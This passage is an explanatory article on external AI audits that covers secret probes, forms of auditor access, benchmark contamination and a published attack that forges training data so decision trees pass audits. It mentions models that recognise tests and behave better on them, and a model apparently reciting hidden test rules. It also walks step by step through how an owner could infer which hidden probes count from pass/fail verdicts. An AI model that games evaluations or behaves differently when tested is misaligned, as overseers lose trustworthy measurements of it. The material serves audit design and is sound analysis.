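# Secret probes in AI audits: what a model owner can learn from the results, and how known tests are special-cased

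## What an audit keeps secret, and from whom

An external AI audit is a test of a model by someone other than its owner, the company that builds or operates it. The owner wants the model to pass. The auditor picks some inputs, gives them to the model, scores the answers and announces a pass or fail verdict. The auditor can try only a tiny share of the inputs the model will receive, so the verdict generalizes from a small sample.

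*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model decides correctly at least 95% of the time. The company saves money every time it denies a claim, so it would benefit most from having a certificate of accuracy and a model that denies nearly everything. If it finds out which claims the auditor will test, it can have both by deciding those claims correctly and denying the rest.

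A probe is one such input together with the rule for scoring the answer. (Interpretability researchers also use the word for a small detector trained on a model's internal activity.) For a language model, the input is usually a prompt, such as a request for help with a weapon, and the rule might count any usable instruction as unacceptable. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) writes such a rule as a function φ(x, M(x)) that takes the input x and the model's answer M(x) and returns 0 or 1. Here, 1 means the answer is unacceptable. Computing the function may require paying a person to read each answer, which is one reason to use the same probes more than once.

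Until recently, the secrecy of audits was mostly a matter between AI companies and the evaluators they invited. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), assesses its internal controls. The law does not prescribe a test with hidden prompts. But the developer must also publish how it engages third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so an auditor who starts with the paperwork will probably rely on the results of probes that someone has run.

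### Four things an auditor can hide

The most obvious thing to keep secret from the model's owner is the text of the probes. An owner who has it can special-case the test by making the model behave better on those inputs than on fresh ones of the same kind. Without the text, the owner can still guess what kind of input to expect and prepare for it, but preparing for a whole kind of input is close to what the auditor wanted anyway.

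An auditor can also let the owner see the prompts but hide which ones count towards the verdict, by mixing in others that it won't score. This helps to the extent that making the model behave well on all of them would cost the owner money or make the model less useful.

An auditor can also keep the correct answers secret. This matters a good deal for exam-style questions, since an owner who has seen a hard chemistry problem still has to find someone to solve it. In many safety tests, the question itself gives away the desired answer. Anyone who reads a request for a nerve agent recipe knows the auditor hopes the model will refuse. When an auditor is testing for a dangerous ability, the owner may want the model to answer incorrectly, which it can do without the owner knowing the correct answer.

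The pass threshold is probably the least harmful of the four to disclose. Luck and colleagues treat it as public, and an honest owner has a fair claim to know the standard it must meet. A dishonest owner, however, would learn how many unacceptable answers it can leave in place and still pass.

The owner has secrets too, above all the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a dispute that was still unresolved in late November 2026, with auditors asking for more access and companies resisting on grounds of trade secrets and privacy. Protecting both sides' secrets is hard because the model and the probe have to be on the same computer, and whoever controls an ordinary computer can read what is on it.

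### What the owner sees under each form of access

In most audits today, the model runs on its owner's servers, and the auditor sends prompts over the internet and reads the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of most current third-party evaluations. The owner can read every prompt and answer, but it can't tell from the queries alone which ones the auditor will score, or how. Even so, Casper and colleagues warn that developers who have information about the tests can change the model's output on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

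In this arrangement, evaluators rely mainly on a promise to protect their prompts. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree not to store or analyse inputs and outputs from outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' express permission. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) is a table covering practice at eight developers as of November 2025. Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai reported that they neither logged nor kept evaluators' inputs and outputs. Anthropic said its external evaluators worked with settings that prevent storage, and OpenAI offered the same on request where technically feasible. The institute listed no external testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

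A company that keeps no logs still runs the prompts through its own machines, and an outside auditor can do little to check what happens to them there. Owners can also receive prompts by agreement. According to the same table, some of Google DeepMind's evaluators share their prompts and the model's responses so that the company can assess and reduce the risks they found. This sharing is useful for safety, but it means those prompts are no longer secret in later audits.

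If the owner hands over the weights, the auditor runs the model on its own hardware, and the owner sees no prompts or answers until the auditor chooses to report them. With full access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity and retrain it to look for dormant abilities. But the owner now has a copy of its most valuable asset on someone else's machines. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run whatever they like on the model without being able to copy it. If the owner hosts that arrangement, though, the probes run on the owner's computers again, so deeper access for the auditor doesn't by itself keep the probes secret from the owner.

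Cryptographers offer another option, the zero-knowledge proof, with which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The owner first sends a commitment, a value that fixes the model without disclosing it. It then runs the model itself and proves that the committed model meets the threshold on the auditor's data. This keeps the model secret, but not the test. In the general scheme that Luck and colleagues distil from earlier work, the auditor sends the owner its whole dataset, which for an accuracy audit means the inputs and the correct answers. The threshold is public and every item counts, so the owner learns all four of the auditor's secrets.

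Such an audit can still work if the auditor chooses the test sequences only after the owner has committed to the weights, as in the protocol of *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is meant for language models. Separately, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) judged in April that generating these proofs remained prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

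The newest option is a secure enclave, a sealed, hardware-protected environment whose contents even the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read. Google DeepMind announced a pilot in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as the end of a trade-off in which either the evaluators disclosed their prompts or the company disclosed its weights. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses and the evaluators could not see the weights.

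Before anyone announces a result, then, the parties stand roughly as follows.

| Form of access | Does the owner see the prompts? | Does it know which count? | Does it see the correct answers? | Does the auditor get the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the owner's servers | Yes, unless it keeps a promise not to look | No | No | No |
| Weights handed over | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of accuracy | Yes | Yes, all of them do | Yes | No |
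| Sealed environment | No | No | No | No |

Under any of these arrangements, the owner also learns something about the probes that decided the result from the feedback, whether that is a verdict, a score or a list of failed items.

### Why the model must not depend on the sample

Suppose the insurance auditor draws 100 claims at random and the model decides 97 of them correctly. That result is evidence about the claims the auditor did not draw, because nothing about the model favoured those 100. The sample might by chance be easier for the model than the rest, but a large difference is unlikely, and the auditor can calculate how unlikely.

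If the company instead sees the 100 claims before it builds the model, it can store the right decision for each of them and deny all other claims. The model then gets a perfect score, even though the auditor drew the claims as randomly as before. But the model now depends on the draw, because the company would have stored different answers for a different 100 claims. The auditor has measured how well the company can copy answers and has learned almost nothing about how the model handles other claims.

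*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, makes the same point about the holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers put aside for testing. A score on the holdout is a valid estimate of a model's true accuracy because the model is independent of the holdout. Using earlier scores on the same data to decide what to try next can break that independence, even if nobody cheats or reads the test data.

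For one fixed model, Hoeffding's bound says how far luck can stretch. Let p be the model's true rate of unacceptable answers over the whole distribution the auditor draws from, and let p̂ be the rate the auditor observes on n independent random probes. Then for any margin δ,

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 probes and a margin of two percentage points, the exponent is −8 and the right-hand side is about 0.0007. The observed rate will therefore miss the true one by two points or more in fewer than one draw in a thousand. The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs or the size of the model. To halve the margin at the same confidence, the auditor needs four times as many probes.

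The probability is over the auditor's random draw, with the model held fixed. The formula therefore gives no protection against a company that can change the model after seeing the claims. It also doesn't cover kinds of input that the auditor's distribution leaves out, so an auditor who samples only English prompts gets no guarantee about Welsh ones.

### A thousand prompts and a hidden hundred

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 prompts at random and sends them all to the owner's servers. Before sending them, it picks 100 at random and tells nobody which. The model passes if at most 5 of its answers to those 100 are unacceptable. Its answers to the other 900 don't count. The owner sees all 1,000 prompts and knows the rule for passing, but doesn't know which 100 count.

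Against a model that the owner fixed in advance, this is a decent test. Take a model that answers unacceptably 20% of the time. To pass, its observed rate has to come out at least 15 points below its true one. The auditor worries about luck in that direction only, so the factor of 2 drops out of the bound, which gives e^(−4.5), or about 1.1%. (Hoeffding's bound is generous to the model. The exact probability is about 2 in 100,000.)

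Suppose an owner recognises the prompts and can make the model answer any of them acceptably, but each one takes work, so it would rather not fix all 1,000. If it fixes 900 chosen at random, 100 unacceptable answers remain. On average, 10 of those are among the 100 deciding probes, and the model passes only about one time in twenty. If the owner knew which 100 counted, it could fix just 95 of them, leave the other 905 answers unacceptable, and pass every time.

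An owner willing to special-case all 1,000 prompts doesn't need to know which hundred the auditor picked. Its model will pass on any hundred, and passing doesn't show how the model will treat a prompt outside the 1,000.

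## Special-casing: passing a known test without having the property

Special-casing shows up as a gap between a model's scores on probes its owner knows about and on newly drawn ones. If a model answers 98% of the known probes acceptably but 80% of the newly drawn ones, the gap is 18 percentage points, and the auditor was trying to measure the 80%.

A small gap between the pass rates on known and fresh probes can be due to chance. With 1,000 probes of each kind, chance alone produces a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points in at most one comparison in twenty. A gap of 18 points needs another explanation, though special-casing isn't the only possible one.

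### Other ways to get a good score

| What happened | Known probes | Fresh probes of the same kind | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner special-cased the test | Good | Worse | Worse |
| Test questions slipped into the training data | Good | Worse | Worse |
| The model really improved | Good | Good | Good |
| The test measures the wrong thing | Good | Good | Poor, in the respect that matters |
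| The model recognises tests | Good | Good | Worse |

An auditor can't distinguish special-casing from accidental contamination by scores alone. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports accidental contamination of its own logic test. The test items and some of the training data came from the same pool of problems. The researchers had assumed that the pool was used only for testing, so their script checked only the other sources for overlap. Of the 450 test items, 175 (38.9%) shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with the training data. Removing those items changed the compared models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 points, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have corrected them.

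The two cases differ in whether the owner knew. That matters a lot for deciding on a fine, but much less for the verdict, because the score is equally uninformative in both cases.

A test measures the wrong thing when its scoring rule or choice of inputs misses what the auditor cares about. An auditor who counts only refusals of dangerous requests will pass a model that refuses everything, including a nurse's question about doses. The model will also pass new probes scored by the same rule.

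Fresh probes also fail to expose a model that has learned, perhaps without anyone intending it, to behave better whenever an input looks like a test. The auditor can try disguising the probes as ordinary traffic. If the model then behaves worse, it was probably reacting to signs of a test. If the scoring rule is at fault, the disguise makes no difference.

### Cars and compilers

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency sent Volkswagen a notice of violation over diesel cars whose software detected when they were on a test stand. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, all of which follow a predictable pattern in the official test. The cars ran their full emissions controls during a test, but on the road the software weakened the controls and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount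 of nitrogen oxides. Under US regulations, such a mechanism is a defeat device because it makes the controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use.

Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the software, however many cars the agency picked at random, because every laboratory test followed the same procedure. Researchers at West Virginia University had come across the discrepancy by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen had deliberately built a product that recognises tests, and an online platform can do much the same by recognising an auditor's account.

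Compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for a processor, provide a narrower example. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes a set of programs on which manufacturers compete for speed. In early 2024 it marked more than 2,000 published results as invalid because an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to speed it up in a way that would help few other programs. SPEC's rules allow manufacturers to take ideas for optimisations from a benchmark, whatever the engineers' motives, as long as the result also helps a class of programs larger than that benchmark.

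### Hard cases

SPEC's rule is also a useful guide for AI models. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives usable instructions in reply to 40 out of 200 dangerous requests, a score of 80%, and sends the owner the list. The owner would be irresponsible to ignore it. But if the owner special-cases those 40 requests by adding a filter that blocks their exact wording, the model will score 100% on the old test and still score 80% on fresh requests.

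Suppose the owner retrains the model instead. It now refuses all 200 requests and scores 86% on a fresh draw. The model is safer by 6 points, but the old test overstates its safety by 14. The owner has acted well but has still special-cased the test in the sense that matters to the next auditor. The evaluator should keep reporting failures, but even after an honest repair, it can't count the same requests as evidence that the repair worked in general.

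Training on similar prompts is easier to defend. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of test questions that end up in training data, calls it benchmaxxing when developers imitate a benchmark's questions or tune a model to its answer format without training on the test questions themselves. If the model does equally well on new questions, it has improved at that kind of question, and the auditor has no reason to object. But the training may also teach it habits that raise its score only on this test.

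MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo, is designed to detect such habits. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an older benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the solutions and tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may well be due to special-casing, but the altered tasks aren't a fresh draw from the original distribution and could simply be harder. Measuring how much harder they are would require a model that had certainly never been trained for DeepSWE, and the comparison doesn't include one.

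Soofi S, an open German-English language model released in July 2026 by a consortium of German research institutes and companies, was trained by mistake on paraphrased test questions. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developers wanted to include rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in both languages, as about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training. Their script found practice questions by looking for sections labelled "train". GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has only one section, which contains the test but is labelled "train" by default. So the model trained on reworded GPQA questions, in English and in machine-translated German.

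The developers had been tracking the model's scores throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, the score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 during that phase. Scores on a programming benchmark rose by 18.3 points and on another science benchmark by 9.0, so the GPQA gain didn't stand out. Outsiders found the questions shortly after the release by reading the published training data, which they couldn't have done if the owner had kept the data private.

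At the launch, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that the German training recipe raised the GPQA-Diamond score 9.6 points above that of an Nvidia model with the same architecture. We can't tell how much of that lead was real, because Droste and colleagues report no training run without the leaked questions. They have since withdrawn the GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all 16 models they compared. They also found that three other benchmarks, on which they had never reported scores, had entered the training data the same way.

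A model that has learned the answer to a reworded chemistry question does know some chemistry, but the question was in the test to represent thousands of others that the model hasn't learned. If the developers had known what was in the data, training on it would have been special-casing, even though the questions were reworded.

Rewording test questions makes it harder to catch that a model was trained on them. The consortium now checks each benchmark against a list of sections that are safe to train on, and also searches its training data for runs of words that match test questions. The list would have prevented this accident, but the word search probably wouldn't have, since a paraphrase shares few long runs of words with the original and a translation shares almost none. A better check on the model is to give it questions it can't have seen. According to The Decoder, the company Ellamind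 did this with test data it had deliberately withheld, and confirmed the results. Ellamind is a member of the consortium, so the check wasn't independent.

### Models that recite the test

There is a more direct check for word-for-word copies. A base model is a language model that has not yet been trained to be an assistant, and it continues whatever text it receives. Evaluators usually show it a few solved examples and one test question, then cut it off after the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* instead let four public base models keep writing on 20 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and science, then searched the output for other questions from the same benchmark.

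A question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which had been in the input. The search ignored differences in capitals and spacing but allowed no paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the reference solution, and a different program that worked didn't count.

The study then recalculated each model's scores, marking every recited question wrong and keeping the total number of questions the same. In the table below, HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and the averages cover all 20 benchmarks.

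| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, and Hy3 moves from third to first. ERNIE also recited 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and 34.6% of the main GPQA set. In one HumanEval problem it reproduced a typo from the original, "examble", which is hard to explain unless the model had seen the text.

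The adjusted averages don't estimate how the models would do on fresh questions, because a model may have been able to solve a problem it had also memorised. Marking every recited question wrong cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.66. But the strict matching rule would have missed reworded questions like those in Soofi S. A newly written test would show how well any of these models does on fresh questions.

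The study also can't show whether anyone deliberately put the questions in ERNIE's training data. Public benchmarks are copied widely online, and a developer who doesn't filter them out will pick some up. But the other three models reproduced no complete questions from OpenBookQA, so contamination on ERNIE's scale is evidently avoidable.

Both the questions and the scoring rules of a test can leak. Terminal-Bench gives an AI agent tasks to carry out on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. In an audit that *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* summarises, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that exist only in those hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. The paper's own rerun, with one attempt per task, found apparent cases of this on 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and on 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

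One of the tasks is to harmonise a melody in four parts in the style of a Bach chorale. The hidden test checks that each voice stays within a certain range, which the instructions don't mention. When Schaeffer and Räuker asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. An automatic judge counted such cases, and some could be good guesses, since a model might guess the range of a tenor from general knowledge. But they also edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules, and the model still applied the old rule. If it had only been guessing what the test required, it should have followed the explicit instruction instead.

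### Forging the training data

An owner who wants to special-case a test could put a table of stored answers in front of the model. An auditor can rule that out by requiring cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one it audited, and that the owner produced that model by running a standard training algorithm on a fixed dataset. Luck and colleagues show that an owner can meet both requirements and still cheat, by running the algorithm correctly on a manipulated dataset.

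They describe the contest as a game:

1. The auditor draws a set of probes at random, and the owner sees them.
2. The owner produces a model h and a training dataset.
3. The auditor runs its check f on the model, the dataset and the probes.
4. The owner wins if the check passes, the model lacks the intended property F over the whole distribution, and the model also meets the owner's private goal L.

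For the insurance company, F means deciding more than 95% of all claims correctly, and L means denying more than 90% of them. Including L makes the game harder to win, but it also makes a win more worrying, because a company has little reason to cheat to get a model it can't use.

The attack works on decision trees, which are popular for jobs such as loan approval and fraud detection. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of questions, each comparing one feature with a threshold, such as whether the claim is for less than $4,000. Each path ends in a leaf that holds the decision. The training algorithm keeps adding questions until all the training cases in each leaf have the same label.

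The recipe, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, starts with the auditor's probes and their correct labels. For each feature of each probe, it adds two decoys, one with that feature raised by a small amount ε and one with it lowered by ε, and labels both "deny". With ten features, each probe gets 20 decoys, so an audit set of 1,000 claims becomes a training set of 21,000. The owner then trains the tree on this set in the usual way.

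In a simplified case, each claim has two features, its amount and the number of days since the policy began. One of the auditor's claims is for $5,000 on day 200 and should be approved. With ε set to 10, its decoys are claims for $4,990 and $5,010 on day 200, and for $5,000 on days 190 and 210. All four are labeled "deny".

Now a real customer claims $5,300 on day 204. The tree approves this claim only if it lands in a leaf marked "approve". Every such leaf contains at least one of the auditor's approved claims, because nothing else in the training data has that label. Suppose the leaf contains the $5,000 claim from day 200. Each question compares one feature with a threshold, so a leaf covers an unbroken range of each feature. A leaf with both the $5,000 claim and the customer's claim would therefore also contain the decoy for $5,010 on day 200. That decoy is labeled "deny", so the algorithm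 would have kept splitting. No such leaf can exist, and the tree denies the customer's claim.

The same argument works for any number of features and any of the auditor's claims. Theorem 1 in the paper is the general version. The finished tree approves a case only if it differs from one of the auditor's probes by less than ε on every feature, so the tree gets every probe right and denies almost everyone else. The owner needs ε to be small compared with the spacing of real cases. If the data are so coarse that many customers look identical to someone in the audit set, those customers also get the right decision, and the owner gains less.

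A variation defeats a fairness audit based on demographic parity, the requirement that two groups, such as men and women, get a yes from the model at nearly the same rate. The owner labels the auditor's probes at random, so that both groups get a yes about half the time, and labels each decoy by the person's group. The resulting tree treats the groups nearly equally on the audit set but decides by sex almost everywhere else. Its random decisions would look odd to anyone who also checked whether they were correct, but demographic parity doesn't require that check.

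### How well the forgery worked

Luck and colleagues tried the attack on six public datasets common in fairness research: ACSEmployment, Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Default Credit, and Communities & Crime. They set aside 30% of each dataset as fresh data and used 1,000 cases as the audit set, or 500 for German Credit, which is smaller. In the most striking result, the model scored over 99% on the audit set and under 30% on fresh cases from the same distribution.

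A score of 30% on yes-or-no questions is worse than chance. The researchers got it that low by going further than Algorithm 1. They gave the decoys the wrong answer instead of always "deny", and reversed the labels in the rest of the training data, so the model learned to be wrong. A real company would rarely want that. The version run on ACSEmployment is closer to the insurance example and more realistic. The model's denial rate approached 100% on fresh cases but stayed close to an honest model's on the audit set. Accuracy on fresh cases fell only to about 60%, because "deny" was the right answer in about 60% of them.

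On three datasets with sex as the protected attribute, the fairness attack made the difference between the groups close to 0 on the audit set and close to 1, the maximum, on fresh data.

The paper also reports that both attacks work when the owner knows only a small fraction of the audit set. This is limited evidence that so little knowledge is enough, because a single setting in the experiment controlled both the owner's knowledge and the share of reversed training labels.

 

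Partial leakage helps an owner most when the model already nearly passes. If the owner knows a share q of the deciding probes and the model is right on a share a of the rest, the model's expected score is q + (1 − q)a. To reach a pass mark of 95%, the owner needs to know half the probes if the model is right on 90% of the rest, and about 93% of them if it is right on only 30%.

An auditor might hope to catch the forgery by examining the training data. Since the data are confidential, earlier researchers proposed running statistical tests on them inside a zero-knowledge proof. One candidate is Welch's t-test, which checks whether two samples have different averages by dividing the difference by its likely random error. The auditor would use it to compare each feature's average in the training data with its average in the audit set.

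The forged data pass easily. The decoys come in pairs on either side of a probe, so in the basic recipe they don't shift the average of any feature. The owner can also add copies of the audit set, without changing what the tree learns, until the decoys make up only a small part of the data. Luck and colleagues prove that this defeats any test that depends on the overall shape of the data and that no single record can affect much. In their experiments, Welch's test at the usual 5% significance level never flagged the forged data.

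The forged data resembled the audit set more closely than honest data did. For the ages of people with one of the two labels, the test statistic was 0.65 with honest training data and 0.003 with forged data, where 0 is a perfect match. According to the paper, an auditor could treat such a close match as suspicious, but the owner can loosen the match a little, though this raises the risk of failing the audit.

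All the proofs and the main experiments concern single decision trees. The attack also worked on three datasets against XGBoost, which combines hundreds of trees, but only after the researchers added more copies of the audit set. The results for neural networks are preliminary. The networks were shallow, with very wide layers chosen to encourage memorisation. On ACSEmployment they averaged 88.8% on the audit set and 69.8% on fresh data, a large gap, but they would still have failed an audit with a pass mark of 95%. The paper doesn't test language models. For those, the recited benchmarks are better evidence that memorisation on this scale is possible.

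### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes for proving facts about a confidential model and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six are schemes for proving accuracy. Their designers don't specify when the owner sees the audit data, but they suggest that a public dataset would do, and an owner can download one before training the model.

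The other three have no such exception. Confidential-PROFITT, a scheme for fair decision trees, relies on the owner to commit to its real training data. In P2NIA, the owner supplies both the audit data and the model's answers, with no proof that the answers came from the model. Confidential-DPproof certifies that training protected the privacy of the people in the data, but the owner can enter the same person's record many times, so that the random noise meant to hide one record is too weak to hide them all. The owner can do this without knowing any probes, so it is forgery without special-casing. Nicolas Papernot, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote Confidential-PROFITT and Confidential-DPproof.

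The cryptography in these schemes does what its designers proved. But each proof is about a particular dataset, and it is a mistake to read it as a statement about future customers.

Three schemes are more resistant to special-casing. FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate for each customer's case, so the owner has no audit set to learn in advance, but it gives no guarantee before the model goes into use. OATH keeps checking the model on customers' real queries, which helps even if the owner chose the data for the initial audit. In a scheme by Kang and colleagues, the owner must commit to its model before the client reveals the test data, an order Luck and colleagues also recommend. Both sides put down a deposit, and the owner loses its deposit if it can't prove the accuracy it claimed.

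## Working out which probes count from the results

The owner in the earlier example can read all 1,000 prompts but doesn't know which 100 decide the verdict. If the auditor keeps the same 100 and allows enough attempts, the owner can identify them all. How many attempts this takes depends on what the auditor reports after each one.

| What the owner hears | Fewest audits that could be enough | Audits needed with a known method |
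|---|---|---|
| The result of each deciding probe | 1 | 1 |
| The number of unacceptable answers | 70 | About 360 on average |
| Pass or fail | 465 | About 570 at most |

The simplest method works when the auditor reports the number of unacceptable answers. The owner answers every prompt acceptably except prompt 1. If the auditor reports one unacceptable answer, prompt 1 counts, and if it reports none, prompt 1 doesn't. The owner then repeats this for each of the other prompts. It learns the whole list after at most 999 audits and passes every one, because the rule allows five unacceptable answers. It can use fewer audits by answering 500 prompts unacceptably at once. If 47 of those count, the other 500 must contain 53, and the owner can keep splitting each half. This takes about 360 audits on average, but the owner fails the early ones.

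If the auditor reports a separate number for each of ten tasks, the owner can make the model fail one prompt per task in the same audit. With 100 prompts in each task, testing all 1,000 takes 100 audits.

The search is worthwhile only if acceptable answers continue to disadvantage the owner, as they do the insurance company. If the only drawback is the work of fixing each answer once, the search saves nothing, because the owner has to do that work before it can find out whether a prompt counts. Finding out requires both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to the prompt.

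### What the search depends on

The search works only if the auditor reuses the same deciding probes and always gives the same answers the same score. The owner must also be able to resubmit, to single out individual prompts, and to tell and control which answers the auditor will find unacceptable.

Suppose the auditor keeps the same 1,000 prompts but draws a new 100 to count in each audit. If the owner fails prompt 1 and the auditor reports no failures, the owner learns that prompt 1 didn't count this time. This doesn't help it in the next audit, because prompt 1 will still have a one in ten chance of counting.

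An owner that gets only one attempt can't act on what it learns, unless the auditor uses the same probes on another model. It also learns very little, because a single pass or fail carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

An owner that never sees the prompts can't make its model fail one chosen prompt, but it can make the model fail on a whole subject or language. If the model answers badly in Welsh and the score drops, some of the prompts that count are in Welsh. The owner then knows something about the kind of test it faces, but not which items are in it. Singling out an item doesn't always require reading it, though. In machine-learning competitions, contestants submit a numbered list of answers, and some of the attacks described below use only the item numbers.

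The owner also has to judge answers as the auditor does. If it writes a reply it considers unacceptable but the auditor lets it pass, the owner will wrongly conclude that the prompt doesn't count. Such a disagreement is unlikely over a working recipe for a nerve agent, but quite likely over a tactless reply to someone in distress. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the owner would have to store its answers or switch the randomness off.

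Inconsistent scoring slows the search but doesn't stop it, because the owner can repeat a trial until the pattern is clear. *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge, 2013) shows that if results are wrong with a fixed probability p, each one carries at most 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). If 11% of results are wrong, each carries at most half a bit, so the minimum of 465 audits roughly doubles.

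### Searching with only a pass or a fail

When the auditor reports only the verdict, the owner learns nothing by making the model fail one prompt on purpose, because the model passes whether or not that prompt counts. The owner first has to bring the model close enough to failing that one more counted failure would change the verdict.

The owner can find a probe that counts by having the model give unacceptable answers to a run of prompts from the start of the list. If the answers to prompts 1 to 500 are unacceptable, about 50 of the probes that count are affected and the model fails. The owner then tries the first 250, then the first 125, and keeps halving the range in which the verdict must change from pass to fail. Ten audits are enough to find the exact prompt where it changes. Suppose the model passes with the first 57 answers unacceptable and fails with the first 58. The rule allows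 five unacceptable answers among the probes that count, so prompt 58 counts, as do exactly five of the first 57.

From then on, the owner keeps the answers to the first 57 prompts unacceptable in every audit, so one more failure that counts will make the model fail the audit. To test prompt 59, the owner makes that answer unacceptable too. The model then fails the audit if prompt 59 counts and passes if it doesn't. To test the first 57, the owner starts with the first 58 answers unacceptable, which fails the audit, and repairs one answer at a time. The verdict changes to pass only if the repaired prompt counts.

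The owner can also test several prompts together. Suppose the model is passing, but one more counted failure would make it fail the audit. If the owner makes it fail seven more prompts and it still passes, none of the seven counts. If a tenth of all prompts count, there is a 48% chance that a group of seven contains none that do.

The owner benefits long before it has the full list of probes that count. After the first ten audits it has a model that passes with 57 unacceptable answers, and every group it clears raises that number.

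### Pooled blood tests

Statisticians have studied this kind of search since 1943, when Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper way to screen US Army recruits for syphilis. The army could mix blood from several recruits and test the mixture. A negative result would clear all of them, so only groups with a positive result would need more tests. The general problem is now called group testing, and *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys it. In our example, the deciding probes correspond to the infected recruits.

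An audit that fails only at the sixth unacceptable answer is like a pooled blood test that turns positive only if at least six people in the pool are infected. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) describes a simple way round such a threshold. A tester who already knows that five particular people are infected can add them to every pool, so that one more infected person turns the test positive. The owner can use its run of 57 prompts in the same way because five of them count, even though it doesn't yet know which five.

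Once the owner has identified some deciding probes, it can also set the threshold anywhere from one to six by choosing how many of them to fail. This is unlikely to help much. According to *Group Testing with Selectable Thresholds* (2026), a tester that can plan each test using earlier results gains little from a choice of thresholds, because the standard methods are already close to the theoretical limit when infections are rare.

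That limit comes from counting. There are about 2^464.4 ways to choose 100 prompts from 1,000, and T audits can produce only 2^T different strings of passes and fails. If there are fewer strings than choices, at least two choices lead to the same string and the owner can't tell them apart. So no method is guaranteed to identify all 100 prompts with fewer than 465 verdicts. Baldassini and colleagues prove that the chance of identifying them all is at most 2^T divided by the number of choices, so even with 455 verdicts it is less than 1 in 600.

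The best-known method, Hwang's, comes close. Hwang chose the size of each group so that the test had about an even chance of coming out positive, then kept halving any positive group until he found one infected member. For K infected people out of N, this takes at most log₂ C(N, K) + K tests, where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K people from N. For 100 infected people out of 1,000, that is about 564 tests, or about 570 including those needed to find the edge first.

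The owner has to choose each audit after seeing the previous result. Aldridge and colleagues report that if a fixed share of the items count and the tester must plan every test in advance, no method beats testing the items one by one. Even a tester that can adapt gains nothing from grouping items once more than about 38% of them count. An auditor that counted 400 of the 1,000 prompts would raise the minimum number of verdicts the owner needs from 465 to 966, but would also have to score four times as many answers.

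How long 465 audits would take depends on how often they happen. With one audit a year, as Illinois will require from 2028, an owner would need more than four centuries. If it can submit a model to an automatic test five times a day, it would need about three months, but it would also have to fail a couple of hundred times, which would probably raise suspicion.

### Weighing coins

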